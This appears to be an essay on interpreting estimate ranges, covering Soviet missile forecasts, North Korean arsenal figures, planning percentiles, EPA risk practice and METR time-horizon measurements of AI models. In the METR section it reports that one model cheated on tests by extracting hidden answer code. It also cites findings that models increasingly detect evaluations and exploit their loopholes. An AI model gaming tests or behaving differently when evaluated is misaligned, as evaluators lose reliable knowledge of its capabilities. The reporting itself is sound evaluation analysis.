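An official who always discounted the top of the range would have badly underestimated Soviet ICBM forces in the 1960s. In October 1963 the agencies forecast in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* that the Soviet Union would probably have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. They loosely indicated the shape of the distribution by calling other force levels within the range "equally possible". By the end of 1969 the Soviets had more than 1,000 launchers, so an official who took 700 as the central value would have been closer than one who correctly took 550.

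Albert Wohlstetter made this argument more systematically in 1974. He had been a leading RAND analyst during the missile gap, and his warnings about the vulnerability of American bombers had relied on the inflated figures. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that Secretaries of Defense presented in the 1960s with the forces the Soviets later built. The actual number exceeded the top of the range in 42 cases, and the middle of the range was too high in only two. He concluded that the government tended to underestimate the threat, contrary to the belief among some Americans that it constantly exaggerated.

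His evidence was good for the forecasts he chose. But they started in 1962, just after the missile gap, and many overlapped because the Secretary presented new forecasts of the same forces every year. One mistaken belief, that the Soviets would be content with a smaller force than America's, could produce dozens of low forecasts. The forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than 51 independent errors would be.

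In 1976, complaints like Wohlstetter's led the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, to let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, see the secret evidence and write a rival assessment to that of the agency's own analysts. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, argued that the CIA had paid too much attention to hardware and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The panel believed those leaders were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

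The panel's criticism of the CIA's method had some force, because the CIA had underestimated the build-up. But many of the panel's own estimates were too high. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and took this lack of evidence as a sign that one might already be in use. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way in 1960 about launch sites that had not been found.

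Later evidence did not suggest that the estimates were generally too low either. In 1989, the CIA reviewed its record and found that its estimates between 1974 and 1986 had consistently overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces. The estimates had been too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again after the mid-1970s. Analysts may have been correcting for their previous errors. No fixed rule for reading the ranges, such as always taking the top or the middle, would have worked throughout.

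### "Up to 60" North Korean weapons

On 8 August 2017 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials had calculated in July that North Korea controlled up to 60 nuclear weapons. The reporters added that some independent experts thought the number was much smaller. The published figure had no lower end and the assessment was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its central value was 55 or 25.

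Independent estimates were lower. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put North Korea's arsenal at 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2017. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory who had visited North Korea's enrichment plant, thought the country had enough material for about 20 to 25. In January 2018 the arms-control analysts Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated that it had enough material for 30 to 60 weapons but had perhaps assembled only 10 to 20.

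Their figures suggest that the estimates could be reconciled if sixty was the number of weapons North Korea could make from its plutonium and enriched uranium, on generous assumptions about how much it had produced and how little each bomb needed. Sixty would then be an upper limit, like the one a power supply sets on a stock of chips. Nobody outside government can confirm this, and the independent estimates also depend on guesses about hidden enrichment plants, so they don't prove that the official figure was wrong.

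Later versions of the estimate included a lower bound. In October 2018 South Korea's unification minister told parliament that estimates ran from 20 to 60 weapons, and a US Army manual of July 2020 gave the same range. But news headlines about the manual went back to "up to 60", which left out the 20 but kept the qualifier that many readers of the window advertisement had dropped.

The estimate was also repeated without its date. According to the manual, North Korea could make about six new weapons a year. At that rate, a ceiling of 60 in July 2017 would have risen to about 78 by July 2020. If 60 was the right ceiling in 2020, it was too high in 2017. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads in January 2024. By that estimate, anyone who read "up to 60" as "about 60" in 2017 would have had a figure that was still too high more than six years later.

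## When is it right to plan for the top of a range?

An official in 2017 might have thought that North Korea had about 25 nuclear weapons but still bought enough interceptors for 60, because too few interceptors would be far worse than too many. That official would have planned for the high estimate without believing it. An AI company does the same if it adds safeguards to a model because it can't rule out a dangerous capability. How far up the range to plan depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

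### Deriving the planning level

Suppose a government wants to own as many advanced chips as its rival. An analyst's median estimate of the rival's stock is 100,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 25,000 to 400,000. Each chip the government buys beyond the rival's total wastes $10,000, and each chip it falls short by costs it $40,000 in lost security.

Adding one chip to the plan saves $40,000 if the rival has more chips than the plan allows for, and wastes $10,000 if the rival has fewer. At a planned level of 100,000 the two cases are equally likely, so the extra chip saves $20,000 and wastes $5,000 on average, and the government should add it. Each further chip is less likely to be needed, so the government should stop adding chips when the expected saving from one more equals the expected waste.

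Let p be the probability that the rival's stock is no larger than the plan. The expected saving is (1 − p) × $40,000 and the expected waste is p × $10,000. They are equal when p is 0.8. In general:

p = cost of shortfall ÷ (cost of shortfall + cost of excess)

The government should therefore plan for the 80th percentile, which for this lognormal distribution is about 203,000 chips. Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to stock.

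| Cost of a missing chip, compared with an unneeded one | Percentile to plan for | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20th | 49,000 |
| The same | 50th | 100,000 |
| 4 times | 80th | 203,000 |
| 9 times | 90th | 295,000 |
| 19 times | 95th | 400,000 |
| 99 times | 99th | 710,000 |

Planning for the top of the interval is right if being one chip short is 19 times as bad as having one chip too many. That may well be true of some weapons, but the planner should be able to defend the ratio.

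In the first row, a diplomat who accuses the rival of smuggling chips may lose more by overstating the number than by understating it, and so should prefer a figure near 49,000. The diplomat needs to adjust the estimate down and the defence planner needs to adjust it up, so an analyst who has already raised it to be safe gives the diplomat a worse number.

The rule assumes that each missing chip adds the same amount of damage. If any shortfall meant losing a war, the planner would have to compare the chance of a shortfall at each level with the cost of reducing that chance.

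### Caution counted twice

Now suppose the planner mistakes 400,000 for the median. Because a shortfall is still four times as costly as a surplus, the planner multiplies this figure by 2.03, as before. The result is about 813,000 chips, near the 99.4th percentile of the analyst's distribution. That level would be right only if a missing chip cost about 154 times as much as an unneeded one.

The planner has counted caution twice, once by starting from the top of the interval and again by adding a margin for the cost of a shortfall. The second step is correct, which makes the error hard to notice. With the costs above, the average loss from each plan is:

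| Plan | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips (no margin) | $2.8 billion |
| 203,000 chips (the right margin) | $2.1 billion |
| 400,000 chips (top of the interval) | $3.1 billion |
| 813,000 chips (caution counted twice) | $6.8 billion |

Ignoring the extra loss from a shortfall would do much less damage than counting it twice. Several people can also double-count it between them without anyone misreading a range, if an analyst reports a "prudent" figure, a planner adds a margin and a contractor adds another.

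Pesticide regulators have a way to avoid this. *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, a 2004 EPA staff paper, explains that managers choose the percentile of exposure at which to regulate based on how much the data already overestimate exposure. They may use the 70th or 80th percentile when the data clearly overestimate it, as they can for people who work with pesticides, and may go up to the 99.9th when the data are close to real exposures, as with some residues in food.

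Planning above the top of a stated interval is sometimes right. If the analyst's "90%" intervals contain the true value only half the time, as people's intervals did in several experiments, the 80th percentile of the chip stock is really about 564,000. A planner who suspects this should check that the analyst hasn't already widened the interval, then widen it and apply the rule.

### Does a range of probabilities imply a single number?

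To apply the rule, officials need probabilities, and they sometimes receive several that conflict. In spring 2011, President Obama received conflicting estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team put it as high as 95%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell at 60%, most others at about 80%, and a few at 30 or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on 50–50.

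Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for choosing between actions, a range of probabilities always implies a single one. Suppose 40% of the marbles in one urn are red, and 80% in another. If you pick an urn at random and draw a marble, your chance of drawing red is 60%. Likewise, an official who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible should act on 60%. Acting on a lower number would give the 40% more weight than the official thinks it deserves. If the official finds the 80% twice as credible as the 40%, the answer becomes 67%.

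On this argument, the width of the range does not affect the choice. "Between 50 and 70%" and "between 20 and 100%" both imply 60% if there is no reason to favour one part of the range over another.

The plain average of the Abbottabad estimates (40, 60, 80 and 95%) is 69%, well above Obama's 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he gave the low estimates too much weight, especially since the lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to doubt the evidence. They also note that people tend to default to 50–50 when a question is complicated. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show whether 50% or 69% was the better judgement.

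Averaging also goes wrong if the analysts have seen different evidence. In an example from the article, two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either of them. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want all the analysts to see the same evidence before anyone combines their estimates.

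The argument applies only to probabilities, so an official can't use it to turn "25,000 to 400,000 chips" into the midpoint, 212,500. Friedman and Zeckhauser say explicitly that analysts should not condense a range of possible weapon counts into one number. But if one expert sees almost no chance that the rival has more than 200,000 chips, and an equally credible expert puts the chance at 50%, the official should act on a chance of about 25%. The official can combine the experts' probabilities for every other number of chips in the same way to find the 80th percentile.

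### When to wait for more evidence

If the width of a range shouldn't affect the choice, it may seem that confidence has no use. Friedman and Zeckhauser give it a narrower job. They want analysts to state how far an estimate might move as new evidence arrives, which they call its "responsiveness". They imagine three reports that Obama could have received, all starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden was in the compound:

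| Evidence expected within a month | What the estimate might become |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Minor | 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) |
| Possibly decisive | 0% (a 15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) |

The possible new estimates average 70% in every row, because an analyst who expected the figure to rise should already have raised it. But the case for waiting differs from row to row. Suppose the president would order a raid at any probability above 55%. If no new evidence is coming, he would order it next month anyway, so waiting only gives bin Laden time to escape. If decisive evidence may arrive, there is a 15% chance that waiting will prevent a raid on the wrong house.

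We can use the same reasoning to estimate what intelligence about the chips is worth. Suppose the government could obtain customs records showing the exact number of shipments. If that number matched the analyst's figure of 200, the 80th percentile would fall from 203,000 to about 170,000, while the median would stay at 100,000. Averaged over everything the records might show, the expected loss would fall from $2.1 billion to about $1.5 billion, so the records are worth about $0.6 billion, minus the cost of any delay.

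### When nobody can defend a probability

Friedman and Zeckhauser's method requires someone to judge how credible each estimate is. Critics argue that under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on probabilities or justify any, the resulting single number is invented. Treating all values as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the scale. If power supply and observed performance show only that the rival has between 25,000 and 400,000 chips, the median is 212,500 on a linear scale and 100,000 on a logarithmic one.

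The dispute is also about how to interpret a preference that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this irrational, because it implies that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. A critic can reply that the preference implies this only if people hold a single probability, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anything might prefer known odds. However, they could choose their colour by tossing a fair coin, which would give them an even chance with the unknown urn too. Paying extra to avoid the unknown urn seems hard to justify in this case, though officials can rarely hedge with a coin toss.

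Under robust rules, a planner assigns no probabilities and chooses an option that does tolerably well throughout the range. The strictest rule is to prepare for the worst case, here 400,000 chips. A milder rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, which is the loss compared with what the planner would have done with perfect knowledge. With the earlier costs, that means preparing for 325,000 chips, because the government would then lose $3 billion whether the rival had 25,000 or 400,000. This rule uses no probabilities, but a planner who assumed that all values were equally likely would also choose 325,000, the 80th percentile of a flat distribution.

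Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe a decision on which the two approaches disagree. A regulator must allow one of two pesticides, and a million people will be exposed to it. Pesticide A gives one person in 10,000 cancer each year. Pesticide B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving cancer to one in 1,000. At these rates, A causes 100 cancers a year, while B causes either none or 1,000, with an average of 50. (The article prints case numbers ten times smaller, but the comparison is the same.)

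B is better on average. A is better under both the worst-case rule and the regret rule, because its worst case is 100 cancers rather than 1,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that anyone exposed should prefer B because it halves their own risk. Risk aversion doesn't change this, since with either pesticide a person gets cancer or doesn't. They also doubt that 1,000 deaths from one cause are worse than 1,000 separate deaths.

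Their argument is convincing if the 5% is reliable. If it isn't, the regulator can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. B causes fewer cancers on average as long as its chance of being harmful is below 10%. If credible experts' estimates range from 2% to 8%, they all support B, and a worst-case rule would reject it against all the evidence. If the estimates range from 1% to 30%, the midpoint supports A, but giving modestly more weight to the lower estimates would support B. A robust rule is much easier to justify in that case, because choosing A limits the harm to 100 cancers a year. If a study could settle whether B is safe, the regulator could use B if it was and A if it wasn't, which would average 5 cancers a year under the 5% estimate.

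### Cautious estimates in health regulation

Nichols and Zeckhauser were attacking the EPA's actual practice. Under its 1986 cancer guidelines, the agency sought a "plausible upper bound" on the risk from a chemical, and officials choosing a policy rarely saw the most likely value or the full range. Assessors added caution at many steps. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, used data from the most sensitive strain of animal, and counted benign tumours with malignant ones. For one measure of risk, they assumed that a person spent an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

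The article's main objection is that caution belongs in the decision, not in the estimate. A family might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, an expected loss of only $100, without believing that the house will burn down. Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the mean instead of a cautious estimate. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious figure but nearly twice the most likely one. The mean suits this choice because the number of cancers rises in proportion to the risk. The government buying chips needed a percentile because one kind of error was worse than the other.

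Uneven caution can also make people less safe. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and banning it may push people towards A. Something similar nearly happened when the EPA cut lead in petrol in 1985. Critics warned that the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, while the estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The EPA went ahead, partly because further analysis suggested that the change would reduce benzene emissions overall.

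In *Risk Assessment at OSHA* (1987), an exchange of letters, Hugh Conway of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration denied that his agency used upper bounds. He doubted that experts' subjective probabilities would improve matters, and noted that using the mean could raise a best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that the aim was accuracy, whether the estimate rose or fell. They praised the agency for reporting a most likely value beside the upper limit, but cited a study commissioned by the Secretary of Labor that had found some of the agency's estimates about ten times too high. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, in the magazine *Resources*, reported that the reassessments of individual chemicals proposed by the late 1980s had all lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of ten.

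The EPA staff paper makes a stronger defence. Many of the laws the agency enforces require it to protect the public with a margin of safety, so its policy is to avoid both underestimating risks and grossly overestimating them. It typically gives managers a central value as well as a high one. The staff also argue that combining cautious inputs doesn't always produce an extreme result, because one highly variable input can matter more than all the others.

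They add that a high percentile isn't always cautious. In their example, 97 of 100 soil samples each contain 1 part per million of a pollutant, and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the mean is about 19 (printed in the paper as 1.947, with the decimal point misplaced). An official who relied on the 95th percentile would miss nearly all of the pollution.

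The legal argument justifies a cautious standard, but regulators could meet that standard by choosing a high percentile of an unbiased distribution, much as they do with pesticides. Scientists disagreed about whether to build caution into the assumptions themselves. A National Academies committee failed to agree in 1994, and its report included one appendix defending cautious assumptions and another arguing for "maximum use of scientific information".

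A US appeals court and the White House have since limited the use of worst cases. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the court ruled that the Endangered Species Act did not let officials give an endangered whale the benefit of the doubt under uncertain evidence by relying on worst-case scenarios or pessimistic assumptions. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a White House executive order of May 2025, cites that case. Under the order, federal agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. In military, foreign and national-security matters, the head of each agency decides how far the order applies.

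## How are measurements of AI models reported, and how are they misread?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a 95% interval with most of its estimates. For the most capable models, the upper bound depends more on a shortage of difficult tests than on the model, so a planner who wants the 80th percentile of a model's ability can't get it by choosing a value between METR's central figure and the upper bound.

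### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shorter ones included picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds), and the longer ones speeding up a program for testing trades (8 hours). Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each of these was the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored as a success or a failure.

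The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.58. The resulting curve predicts that the model succeeds at a third of 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 30-hour ones. It is so shallow that small differences in performance change the horizon a lot. If the model's success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes had been 60% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its 50% horizon would have been twice as long.

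Kwa and colleagues got an interval by resampling the data. They drew families of similar tasks at random, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range of results left after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5%.

### Why the upper bound is unstable

The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower bound is well supported because the suite had many short and medium tasks. There is less evidence for the upper bound, since only 14 tasks were eight hours or longer.

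Suppose a suite has eight very long tasks, each from a different family, and a model passes five and fails three. When the computer draws eight of these tasks with replacement, about 2.3% of samples contain no failures. Without failures on long tasks, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite. These samples are nearly enough to determine the top of a 95% interval by themselves. With 16 long tasks and the same pass rate, only about one sample in 1,800 would contain no failures.

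METR showed the effect with real data in January 2026, when it released a larger suite with 31 long tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, while the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, or about 12 hours, even though the model had not changed. In December, METR had said that its earlier suite couldn't confidently set an upper bound on the horizon, and that it would be surprised if the true figure exceeded 20 hours.

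The improvement didn't last, because models kept getting better. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

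### Mythos and Sol

METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three different estimates (METR, 2026). The table compares METR's figures with two values that a reader might calculate from the ends of the interval.

| Model | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% interval | Midpoint | Geometric mean of the ends |
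|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.5, larger suite | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 32 | 22 |
| Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 22.5 | 14 |
| Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 5,700 | 385 |
| Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 | none given | – | – |

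The Mythos figure combines a floor of "at least 16 hours" with an interval that starts at 8.5 hours, so the floor cannot mean that the true horizon is no shorter than 16 hours. METR seems to have meant that its best estimate was at or beyond the limit of what the suite could measure. Readers therefore have no evidence for taking the interval's midpoint, 32 hours, as the estimate, or for assuming that the true horizon is just above 16 hours.

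Sol's results depend on how METR counts cheating, which it detected more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours.

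Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that best distinguish strong models. The estimate became 71 hours and the upper bound 11,400 hours, or more than five and a half years of full-time work. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound comes entirely from extending a curve beyond the data. For the chip stock, the geometric mean of the interval's ends equaled the median exactly. Here it is 385 hours, more than five times METR's estimate, because the interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale.

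The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates, because resampling doesn't capture uncertainty about how to score a model that cheats. Averaging the three estimates wouldn't help either, since they measure different things about the same attempts.

METR considered none of them robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR said this did not change its conclusions.

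### Uncertainty outside the interval

METR (2026) also tested how much its own modelling choices affect its results. It had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks, which a developer could in principle have trained on, reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

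The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and uses estimates for the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up in that group. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out values from 0% to 60%.

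The fitted curve can give a strictly better model a shorter 50% time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

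Most of these changes kept the estimate inside METR's interval, and METR still thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. However, the changes mostly lowered recent 50% horizons, so an official who responded to doubts about METR's method by choosing an estimate closer to the upper bound would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

The new suite offered a rough check on the old intervals. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals. The exception is a version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old lower bound of 4. The check is weaker than six out of seven suggests, because the intervals are meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks and METR kept 155 of the original 170.

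### What readers got wrong

Press coverage of METR's figures is a good place to check whether people habitually mistake an upper bound for the central estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* used the central estimate in its headline and reported METR's warning that the upper limit of over 20 hours was probably noise.

Reporters covered Sol's results with similar care. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the numbers "barely usable", and R&D World reported the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours along with METR's refusal to endorse any of the estimates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when you put your boots on. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges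 on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained why the scores differed.

These are only five articles, mostly from specialist outlets, and METR had put its warnings next to the numbers. But they suggest that reporters repeat a warning when it comes with the figure.

Transformer also ranked Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, which treats the central estimates as more precise than they are. The intervals for Sol and Mythos overlap almost completely. The comparison is somewhat stronger than this overlap suggests, because part of the error cancels out when a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's score. But in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He couldn't tell whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and complained that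 many people overstated the precision of the measurements. Ignoring an interval seems to be a more common mistake here than reading its top as the middle.

People also misunderstand what the number measures. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI republishes the data, describes the horizon as based on the longest task that a model can complete, although it explains the method correctly. A model with a two-hour horizon fails at many two-hour tasks and succeeds at some longer ones. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

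AI models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon also isn't the time a model can run unattended. It applies only to the kind of work tested. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A reader who assumes the original horizon applies to office work will overestimate a model's ability at that work far more than one who mistakes METR's upper bound for its estimate.

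METR's defence is that the horizon was designed to show a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which is proportionally much narrower than the interval for any single model. That argument is stronger over six years than over one. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. The larger suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

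### Test results as floors

A test shows what a model did with particular instructions, tools and computing time. It might have done more with better instructions and tools or more computing time, so evaluators often treat a score as a lower bound on ability. Results also depend on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its task and lets it run programs or store notes. METR ran the same tasks on two scaffolds and found that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on the first and 78 on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon on the second, 164 minutes against 122, though in its case the difference in task scores could have been due to chance.

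A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that this score required a specialised harness, and that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. Someone comparing Astra with rival models should use 62.7%, because the rivals can be tested under the same conditions. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do when its developer equips it well should use 99.9%, since the lower figure would badly mislead them.

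Models can also underperform without the tester noticing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

But a score is a floor only for the tasks in the test. METR's note on limitations explains that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade, so a benchmark of gradable tasks tends to overstate what the models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares such benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The horizons he derives from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as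 long, respectively.

His comparison is inexact because he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he predicted the benchmark horizons instead of measuring them. Part of the gap also comes from whose working time is measured. On some of METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that METR would list as several hours long might take an expert half an hour. Even so, an official who reads "at least 16 hours" as a minimum for ordinary work probably has far too high an estimate.

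### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies sometimes add safeguards against a capability before they have shown that a model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A statement that a company can't rule out a dangerous capability gives no central value. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard a model needs would be 19 times as bad as adding one it doesn't need. By the same reasoning as for the chip stock, the company should add the safeguard once the chance of the capability passes 5%. A company that put the chance at 6% and one that put it at 60% would both add it, and both could truthfully say that they couldn't rule the capability out. The phrase means that the evidence of safety is insufficient, not that there is evidence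 of danger.

On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two capability thresholds in the company's safety rules. OpenAI didn't say then that Astra had reached that level, or give a probability that it would. On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had met the threshold and designated it the company's first model at that level.

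Someone who read the August statement as "Astra is Critical" therefore turned out to be right, but had no good reason to be so sure at the time. One confirmed case doesn't show how often such suspicions prove correct. To find out, one would have to collect all the models about which a company has said "cannot rule out", including those it later cleared or never tested again. Readers may well take the phrase to mean about an even chance, as they do "possible", though none of the experiments on verbal probabilities tested it.

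OpenAI's later wording was more definite. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as determining in November that two newer models "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity, and that only one of them meets the lower, High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz writes that he doubts the models deserve the Critical level for biological threats, which OpenAI did not assign, but isn't confident that they don't. Unlike "cannot rule out", this wording shows which side he thinks is more likely. METR did the same for Sol when it wrote that it did not believe the model met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

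### The year in *AI 2027*

Readers can also miss the central estimate in a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and far surpass humans by the end of 2027. The title contains a single year, and many readers took it to be the group's median forecast for when this would happen.

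In November 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to the scenario's website to prevent misunderstandings. They explained that 2027 had been their mode at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo had put his own median at 2028.

Mistaking a forecast's mode for its median changes what a reader will count as evidence against it, even if the two are only a year apart. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the time from April 2025 until some event is lognormal, with its mode in October 2027 and its median in October 2028. The forecaster gives only a 28% chance that the event will happen by the modal date, and a 5% chance that it will happen after the spring of 2034. If the event has not happened by the end of 2027, someone who took the mode for the median will think the forecast has failed more badly than it has.

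AI 2027 is partly responsible for this reading because it has a date in its title. Naam, for instance, compares the scenario's path with real data and finds that it overestimates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. He notes that the group has since updated its forecasts. His criticism of the path is fair even if 2027 was never the median, because a median of 2028 would not explain so large a gap.

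A single year could not have conveyed how uncertain such dates are. METR's note on limitations describes a later model from the same group in which changing one parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and there is little data on what its value should be.

### Results with no margin of error

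METR's intervals are wide and incomplete, but many evaluations don't include any. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. The studies contained 28 reports of results on common fairness measures. Of these, 21 gave single figures with no measure of variability, three included a measure of variability for some results, and four included one for every result. All the studies came from one earlier survey of hiring research, so the proportion may differ in other fields. The review didn't examine how employers understood the published results.

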